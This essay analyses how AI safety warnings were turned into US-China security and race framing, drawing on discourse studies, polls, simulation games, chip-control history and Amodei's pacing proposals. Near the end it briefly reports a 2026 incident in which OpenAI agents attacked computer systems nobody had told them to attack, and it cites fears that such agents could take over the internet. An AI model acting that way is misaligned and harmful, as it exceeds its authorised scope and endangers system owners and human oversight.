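Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official Chinese, American and European Union texts from 2023 to 2025. They measured which words appear near "safety", or its Chinese counterpart *anquan*, more often than chance would produce. The strongest association was with "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate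 different things, which makes coordination very difficult even when they sincerely want it.

The American part of this result is fragile because it may rest on a single mention of "robustness". Guo and Zhang slid a window of 15 words along each text, so a word that occurs once falls into 15 windows, and "robustness" falls into exactly 15. "Stability" falls into 135 windows of the Chinese texts, which takes at least nine mentions. The link between *anquan* and social order is therefore better supported, and it fits what Zeng found by other means. But governments with different ideas of safety can still compete, for example for the same chips.

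More recent Chinese texts combine warnings, offers of cooperation and plans for growth. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That September the government released a revised AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned of several catastrophic risks, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics*. The AI+ Initiative, the most detailed national strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry and services. It does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

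The Five-Year Plan is much more forceful about chips. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, as Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The phrase is also a central term in securitization theory. The overlap may be a coincidence of translation, but the wording suggests that Chinese leaders see dependence on foreign chips as more of an emergency than advanced AI.

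Observers disagree about what China's offers of cooperation mean. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls the proposed organization "a parallel-institution play" meant to challenge the American and British institutes that test advanced models. Others see a real opening for talks. The wording fits both readings, and only China's behaviour in a negotiation could show which is right.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

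Many American officials and company leaders say that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence first. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to study the dangers of describing AI development as a race. They noted that this rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But they treated the rhetoric as a separate danger from the race, because it could do harm even if nobody was racing yet.

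Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, has since made the stronger claim that China is not in the race at all. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in 2025. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and the country's leaders have not made it a national goal. They want AI to raise productivity and help the economy move away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. In their view, the race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

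Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race toward a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to an article in Transformer by one of his co-authors. He thinks the story could be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best if both cooperate, a false belief that the rival will race is enough to start one. American fears of a German atomic bomb and a Soviet lead in missiles had similar effects.

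The 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks, an American researcher, that this language made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes a security dilemma in which each side's rhetoric weakens the other side's advocates of caution.

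The best evidence on the other side concerns what China is building. Chan agrees that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, but he describes their drive for self-sufficiency in chips as "Manhattan Project-like". DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the country's leading AI developers, however, talk about trying to achieve AGI. In April 2026 Chan put Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an article describing Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" and probably able to follow closely if an American company reached superintelligence. Some Chinese scholars also share the American view of the stakes. After ChatGPT's release, researchers at Huaqiao University wrote in *A Reshaped World?*, translated by CSIS, that leadership in AI would be pivotal to the distribution of global power.

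Spending figures seem to support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. By Chan's figures, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, roughly nine times as much per company per year. But Chan attributes the gap partly to export controls and a shortage of capital. If China is spending less because it can't spend more, its leaders could become more ambitious once they have enough chips. The absence of AGI from China's public plans is also weak evidence, because a government that wanted to win a race to AGI might not announce it. The lack of any move to centralize computing power, which Transformer also reports, is stronger evidence, because a crash programme would need centralized computing power and outsiders would probably notice.

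Much of the disagreement comes from using "race" to mean different things. China's chip programme fits the earlier definition of racing fairly well, although Chan says that American export controls did much to accelerate it, which makes it partly a response to those controls. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of a state programme to reach superintelligence first. There is good support for the claim that Beijing was not running such a programme as of spring 2026, but not for the broader claim that China is not racing in AI.

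Commentators also dispute whether a country can win an AI race or would gain much by winning. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Chan's testimony gives this some support, since American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of training models on the outputs of American ones. The Lowy Institute article also expresses doubt that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. If so, a government has less to gain from leading and less to fear from coming second, regardless of China's intentions.

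Showing that China is not racing to build superintelligence would not be enough to make the United States hold back. It would remove the fear of coming second, but a government that wants to dominate has a reason to race even if nobody else is racing, as in case (a) of the worked example. American companies would also still be racing one another.

### From words to policy

Counting words in documents cannot establish that the words caused a policy. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI to study AI as a matter of national security, so AI was on the security agenda before the commission wrote anything. Its report may have persuaded officials, or it may mainly have recorded what they already thought. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* sorts 44 documents into narratives of opportunity, risk and control, and concludes that these narratives interact to shape political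 priorities. The documents alone cannot support this conclusion, because the priorities may have come before the narratives.

Official language can also differ from what officials do. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe how governance should work, not necessarily how it is enforced. Biden's executive order, the clearest American example of risk-based language, was in force for less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

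Researchers also cannot tell from the texts alone whether the audience believed them. In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to reporting in *The New Yorker* cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". A researcher who had only Altman's words would find a clear attempt to securitize AI but would not know that this official had rejected it.

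## Survey experiments, polls and simulation games

Survey experiments can test whether a message changes people's minds by giving people different messages at random and comparing their answers. Polls can show whether people prefer safety or beating China when they must choose between them, and simulation games can show what people do in the role of a government or company in an AI race.

### Four versions of a news story

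In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey of 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based in Oxford. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment within it. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter of them read nothing more, and the rest each read one of these additions:

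- **China could win.** A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- **The race could cause a war.** Both countries might deploy military AI that they could not control. Elon Musk warned that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **AI could ruin civilization.** This used the same passage about uncontrolled military AI but ended with Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but could also do good.

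Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. GovAI's *Appendix B* lists the shares of respondents who agreed strongly or somewhat.

| Added message | Invest more in military AI | Work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
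| None | 49% | 49% |
| China could win | 48% | 46% |
| The race could cause a war | 46% | 50% |
| AI could ruin civilization | 50% | 51% |

Only the warning about war had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, which appears to be a relative fall in the average score. The share who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. GovAI's *Executive summary* says more cautiously that the message "slightly decreases" support. Even if no message had any effect, six independent comparisons (three messages on two questions) would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one result that looked significant at the usual 5% level.

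The warnings about war and about civilization differed only in their closing quotations. Musk blamed competition between countries, whereas Hawking blamed AI and ended hopefully. Fear of an AI race may therefore encourage restraint more than fear of the technology does, but one pair of quotations is weak evidence for this.

Another surprise is that the message about China did not increase support for military spending. This may be because all participants, including those who received no further message, had already read about an arms race. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a little more talk of a race, not the effect of such talk compared with none.

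The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so many people apparently saw no conflict between building more military AI and cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, that explain how one policy could undermine the other. Years of speeches and news coverage could change opinions much more than a single paragraph read once.

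### Fear with and without a remedy

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, later ran three online experiments to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, as critics often complain. According to DIZH, a Zurich research programme, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, and their concern about present problems stayed high even after they read dramatic warnings. This answers the complaint, but it doesn't show whether the warnings made anyone favour a treaty or a race.

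Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives.

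The psychology of fear offers another explanation. For the doctoral thesis *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* at the University of Strathclyde, McGillen (2021) ran four experiments on how people respond to securitizing moves. McGillen measured how threatening participants considered an issue and how strongly they supported a security response, tracked their fear over time, and compared messages that differed in efficacy, meaning how far they convinced people that a response would work.

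The most effective messages aroused fear and then reduced it. Messages that aroused fear without reducing it enough were associated with more defensive reactions, such as dismissing the message or feeling manipulated, and with less support for a response. Contrary to McGillen's expectation, reminders of death had no effect on these attitudes.

The thesis is not about AI, but it suggests that a warning works badly if it offers no remedy. The one-sentence 2023 statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war proposed no particular measure. People frightened by such a statement could dismiss it or look for reassurance elsewhere. A promise that their country will build powerful AI first and keep it safe could reassure them as well as a treaty could, and may be easier to believe if nobody has shown how inspectors would check compliance with a treaty. McGillen's experiments did not compare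 racing with restraint, so this is an extrapolation, but it would explain how a safety warning could help someone who wants to race.

A remedy can also address fear of a rival. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative American men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They took this worry, which is usually an argument against regulation, as a reason to regulate both countries.

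People in other countries also seem open to international rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies with randomly varied features. Respondents in seven countries preferred safety to innovation and international to national regulation. Their preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing, and stronger for military AI. Those who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more strongly.

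However, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including the United States and China, found that people who saw more risk in AI tended to be more supportive of military AI. This is only a correlation, and these people may worry more about security in general. But it is consistent with Zhang and Dafoe's survey, in which many people wanted protection from both a rival and the technology itself.

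### Slowing down or beating China

Polls give conflicting impressions of what Americans want, largely because their wording differs. For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND asked 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 72% chose at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the government that the country must win, but the question did not mention any drawbacks of leading. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults a similar question with answers in words instead of numbers, and only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important.

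People see leading in AI as less urgent when they rate it alongside other goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

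Other polls ask people to choose between AI safety and competitiveness. In March 2025, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that 62% of American voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". Only 20% wanted fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this increased the risk from AI. Few people object to "safe and fair", so the wording favoured the first answer. But Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when the firm asked 2,702 registered voters directly about China in April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead.

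A Politico poll that September found less support for restraint. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Donald Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. The two polls may differ because "stricter rules" sounds compatible with winning, while "slow down" does not. At the least, many people who think AI could destroy humanity do not conclude that their country should hold back.

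An undated poll by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, gives the clearest sign that mentioning China changes people's answers. The group asked people whether they preferred limits on AI development, then asked again after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader.

| Preferred policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Rapid development | 19% | 33% |

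These changes are several times larger than any in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment. The method may explain some of the difference. Respondents heard an argument and then the same question again, so they could guess what the pollster expected, and no comparison group heard a different argument. Even so, limits remained more popular than speed. The poll also found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. In a stag hunt, such distrust gives even someone who fears the technology a reason to race.

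On its page, the group gives advice on using the results and notes that the threat from China can "soften support" for restrictions. Sponsors on the other side also publish polls that suit them. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports one paid for by a coalition of artists and writers whose work AI threatens.

The choice between safety and leadership also leaves out denial, which limits only the rival. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, a majority supported slowing China's AI development as well as stricter rules at home. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a pilot experiment with 199 Americans, Zhang and Zu described a technology, such as an AI chatbot, and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. On a scale where higher scores meant more encouragement, advanced technology averaged 3.5 if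 it was American, 2.9 if it came from a friendly country and 2.6 if it came from a competitor. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people can respond to a security threat by restricting the rival's AI and leaving their own country's alone.

All these studies measure public opinion, and officials may respond differently. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, although most Americans thought AI was moving too fast.

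### Playing the race

Simulation games come closer to the position of officials, because players have to make decisions and deal with what other teams do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represent two governments, such as the United States and China, and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but some outcomes count as a loss for everyone.

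The companies generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. They tended to side with their own governments, which split the players into an American bloc and a Chinese one. When one bloc was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the most advanced level in the game, the other often used military force to stop it. Stealing models or research secrets was among the most common moves.

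Cooperation usually came about through governments, which nationalized their companies or formed partnerships with them. Even then, the players struggled to trust one another, and teams that had agreed to slow down often deceived their partners. The good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

The facilitators came to think that an agreement between the rivals had to guarantee each government's autonomy, whether or not it was democratic. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race if such an agreement protected Western states. In the earlier worked example for game models, such a guarantee would reduce L, the loss from coming second, because the losing country would keep its political system.

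Many players already knew about the dangers of AI. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. Such people still raced, which suggests that knowing about the danger is not enough to prevent racing when players face a rival team.

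The game's design also explains some of the racing, because its creators built it to resemble a race. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, judged the results of players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the sessions. They also did not vary how they described the threat, so the game cannot show whether warning players of a danger to humanity would lead to more cooperation than warning them about China.

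The players had nothing real at stake either. Someone playing a president can start a war without killing anyone, which may make the games more violent than real politics. But that player can also accept Chinese leadership in AI without facing Congress or the voters, so the games may also make agreement look easier than it is.

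## What became of safety advocates' security warnings

Safety advocates have also warned real officials, and governments acted on many of the warnings. Until 2026, though, most of the measures that followed either tested AI or kept it from China, and hardly any limited how fast American companies could build it.

### From a pause to testing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading lab did so.

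In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories described a threat to humanity and blamed no country. They proposed no remedy, which let people who disagreed about remedies sign together but left the choice of remedy to governments.

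Governments mostly responded by studying and testing AI. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test new models, and Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Neither country limited how powerful models could be. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two weeks before he signed the statement, but Congress did not create one. The advocates had allies in seeking the milder measures, since the leading companies supported voluntary testing and Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation.

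In July 2023, less than two months later, one of the signatories, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, told senators that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" over the next two to three years, and that a pause would hand American power to adversaries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, argues that this framing encourages acceleration rather than regulation. But Amodei also asked for a system of testing and auditing for powerful models. Officials could accept his argument against a pause without adopting the testing system, or the reverse.

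### Who argued for chip controls, and why

The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, traces the key work on the restrictions to several people who had overlapped at CSET, a Georgetown think tank, and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked at the National Security Commission on AI. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers.

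Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk, funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. (Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its main funder.) People worried about catastrophe therefore had access to the officials who wrote the policy, but their worry was not necessarily decisive, because Chhabra and Buchanan were national security specialists and many other people wanted the same controls for other reasons.

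| Who favoured controls | Why |
|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence officials | China's armed forces and security services could use AI |
| The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt | China could overtake the United States in a technology central to national power |
| Officials who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon | The first country to reach it might dominate permanently |
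| Some safety advocates | A longer American lead would leave more time for caution |
| Anthropic | Democracies should lead, and a longer lead would make a slowdown affordable; controls also hold back its Chinese competitors |

Someone who wants a lead in AI to allow time for caution must eventually give up some of it by slowing down, which someone who wants dominance would rather not do. The controls serve both aims, so adopting them did not commit the government to caution.

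Chhabra later became Anthropic's head of national security. In December 2025, he told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and the tools for making them was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). By his figures, the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and companies were making perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep as large a lead as possible, and thought the Biden administration had acted too slowly.

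Chhabra urged the government not to sell China H200-class chips, which perform nearly as well as Nvidia's best. Six days later, President Trump said he would allow the sales. Nvidia had called the export controls misguided, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Sacks was as committed to beating China as Chhabra. The same fear of a rival could therefore lead to either selling the chips or withholding them, depending on who held office and how they expected to win.

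### The entente and "Situational Awareness"

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei made chip controls part of a larger plan, which he called an "entente strategy" and credited to a draft from RAND. As Transformer describes it, a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly and deny their rivals the chips needed to keep up. The allies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior, AI-equipped military.

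The Biden administration was already carrying out the denial part of this plan. Neither it nor the Trump administration adopted the plan's offer of shared benefits in return for democratic reform. Officials in Beijing would probably have found the offer unattractive anyway, because accepting it would have ended the Communist Party's hold on power. The facilitators of the AI race game described earlier concluded that an agreement had to guarantee each government's autonomy. The entente strategy threatens that autonomy, and so gives China's leaders a strong reason to fear coming second.

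Leopold Aschenbrenner had published "Situational Awareness" four months earlier, in June 2024. He asked for a trillion-dollar expansion of data centres and electricity supply, much tighter security at AI laboratories, and eventually a government project to build superintelligence. He also wanted the United States to have a lead of one or two years, which he thought would give it time to get safety right, perhaps by spending an extra six months on alignment at the critical moment.

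Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, replied that summer with a critique based on Sears's dissertation. Aschenbrenner's essay used "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to a danger to humanity from AI, while three described an "existential race" with China. Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to start a race as well as predicting one, and that he had dismissed a pause in a few words without arguing against it.

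Word counts are weak evidence of how Aschenbrenner weighed the dangers. He may have used "national security" 31 times because he was addressing officials who care about it, and he took loss of control seriously enough to want a lead with some margin for dealing with it. The more important disagreement is over whether a government would ever use that margin. Futerman thought that officials who had come to see AI as essential to national survival would keep racing even with a comfortable lead, as the United States did after the German bomb project and the missile gap both proved illusory.

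Another of Futerman's arguments has held up less well, because private companies have paid for AI's expansion without waiting for a government project. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to be enormously expensive, so Futerman reasoned that it might arrive much later if nobody persuaded the government to treat it as an emergency.

This spending also makes it hard to credit Aschenbrenner with the part of his programme that came true, the building of data centres, because companies had commercial reasons to build them. He had a commercial interest too. Soon after the essay appeared he set up a hedge fund, which has invested more than $1.5 billion, mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Other parts of his programme did not come true. The laboratories stayed in private hands, and no administration set aside part of the American lead for safety work.

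### A Manhattan Project and an alternative to it

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. It asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and data centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority in defence procurement. It described AGI much as safety advocates did, as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It did not make the programme conditional on anyone knowing how to control such a system.

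Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to the head of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Congress did not fund the programme. A year later the Trump administration compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission was a plan to use AI in scientific research. The recommendation is therefore better evidence of how some people in Washington had come to think than of what the government did.

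Hendrycks answered the commission in March 2025 with "Superintelligence Strategy". He wrote it with two people from defence and industry, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. Six weeks earlier, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

The three opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because China would notice and might sabotage it. Their alternative was Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the threat of mutual sabotage described earlier. They also wanted governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights and stop terrorists from misusing AI, and the United States to make more of its own chips and drones.

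The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed several similar measures, including exploring ways to check where chips are, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and testing models for national security risks. Others had suggested all three before Hendrycks and his co-authors did. The plan left out deterrence by sabotage, the one idea that would have restrained American companies as well as Chinese ones.

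In two years Hendrycks had gone from a statement about humanity to a strategy for competing nations. He may have changed his mind about what was achievable, or chosen language that Washington would listen to. He still wanted, among other things, to prevent an uncontrolled race. But each new version of the warning contained more that a government could adopt without restraining itself.

### When safety became security

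At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Safety advocates had asked for expert government bodies that could test models before release, and both institutes kept testing. The British institute concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, continued to study loss of control, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Commenting on the American change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed American center would test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign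 rules that burdened American companies. Testing remained largely voluntary in both countries.

Advocates who worried mainly about catastrophe lost less than those who worried about discrimination. Some in the first group had always wanted the institutes to focus on severe dangers. The pressure to rename the institutes came from others, particularly politicians who associated "safety" with censorship and ministers who wanted AI to bring economic growth.

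Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, think the advocates share the blame. Their argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* starts from safety engineering, where society first decides how much risk it will accept and engineers must then show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below that threshold. For example, the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A common industrial standard allows a safety system with the highest rating to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

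AI companies set no comparable numbers. They promise, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism". In their view, companies and "AI safety" organizations have replaced an engineering term with speculation about what models might intend, and then used fear of extinction and of China to rush poorly tested models into military use. They add that this made it easier for Vance to dismiss safety as hand-wringing, although safety engineering keeps weapons and power stations working. Rushing the models into use could also harm the country it is supposed to protect, because an adversary could exploit weaknesses in a commercial model that the armed forces rely on.

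Khlaaf and West make a strong case that AI safety advocates use engineering terms more loosely than engineers do. Their evidence that advocates caused the armed forces to accept lower standards is weaker. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI quickly, and many advocates wanted slower deployment. Conventional thresholds are also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, since nobody knows every use it will have or how often it will fail. The dangers that Khlaaf and West called speculative in 2025 look less so since 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

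### The race as an argument against regulation

Companies cited competition from China to resist regulation before most people had heard of AI catastrophe. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook brought notes to the Senate warning that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese ones. Opponents later made the same argument against a bill that safety advocates had helped to write.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic dangers before releasing them. An organization linked to the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI argued that the federal government should write the rules for such models because they affected national security and competitiveness.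 The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

It is hard to say how much the talk of China mattered. Newsom said he objected because the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Companies also raised many concerns about costs and legal liability. A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not make them pass a test before release.

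Abiri calls the wider argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the ban. Anthropic, which says it was founded to make AI development safer, told the government that year that it supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" in AI. Google and OpenAI asked for relief from state rules. The three companies made different requests, but all spoke of national leadership and security.

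Abiri accepts that AI affects national security but disputes three assumptions behind the case for deregulation: that it would produce a lasting lead, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that the speed gained would be worth more than the safety lost. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so an advantage gained by dropping safeguards may not last. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about liability. Deregulation also leaves everyone more exposed to dangers such as AI-designed pathogens, whichever country is ahead.

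Performance figures suggest that leads are short, but a small gap in test scores can still represent months of work. Abiri can grant that a short lead has some value and still argue that it does not justify a permanent loss of safeguards.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, though the evidence is weaker because officials there deliberate in private. A draft of China's 2023 rules for generative AI would have required a licence for every service. The final version dropped that requirement, which might have slowed Chinese companies, but kept security assessments and political controls on content, which protected the regime.

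### Rivalry before the warnings

Defenders of the advocates can point out that the rivalry is older than the advocates' influence and was under way before ChatGPT and the extinction statement. In 2017 China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. A sponsored article from the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces. Chhabra credits the first Trump administration with persuading the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines from China and with restricting sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

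The advocates therefore did not create the rivalry, and some form of chip controls would probably have come without them, but they may have made the rivalry more intense. After ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer, senior officials became interested in the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a decisive advantage. Writers on AI risk had developed these ideas to explain why the technology was dangerous. Officials who accepted them had a new reason to be cautious, but also believed there was much more to gain by winning.

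Security language also produced some protections that ordinary politics might not have. Biden's reporting rule for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for national emergencies. A president could use it without waiting for Congress, which had passed no general AI law. Fear of Chinese spies gave companies a reason to guard their model weights, which also makes it harder for criminals to steal them. The American testing centre survived after the next president revoked Biden's order, probably because its new mission was security.

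These gains are real but limited. Testing restrains a developer only if a bad result can stop or delay a release, and developers decided for themselves whether it would. Protecting a model from theft denies it to others but does not restrict its owner. And a new president can cancel a predecessor's emergency measures in a day.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei again combined restraint with rivalry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. But he had changed his mind about slowing down, because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because the incident with OpenAI's agents suggested to him that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

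He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could verify it.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that in the second step of Amodei's plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese projects. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that these measures could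 widen the American lead significantly over three to five years (Global Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*). Under his plan, a wider lead would give American companies more time to slow down.

The plan's own figures show how difficult this is. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he later wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. They could not slow down by a year or two and stay ahead unless the export controls first widened the lead, while AI kept improving, or China slowed down too.

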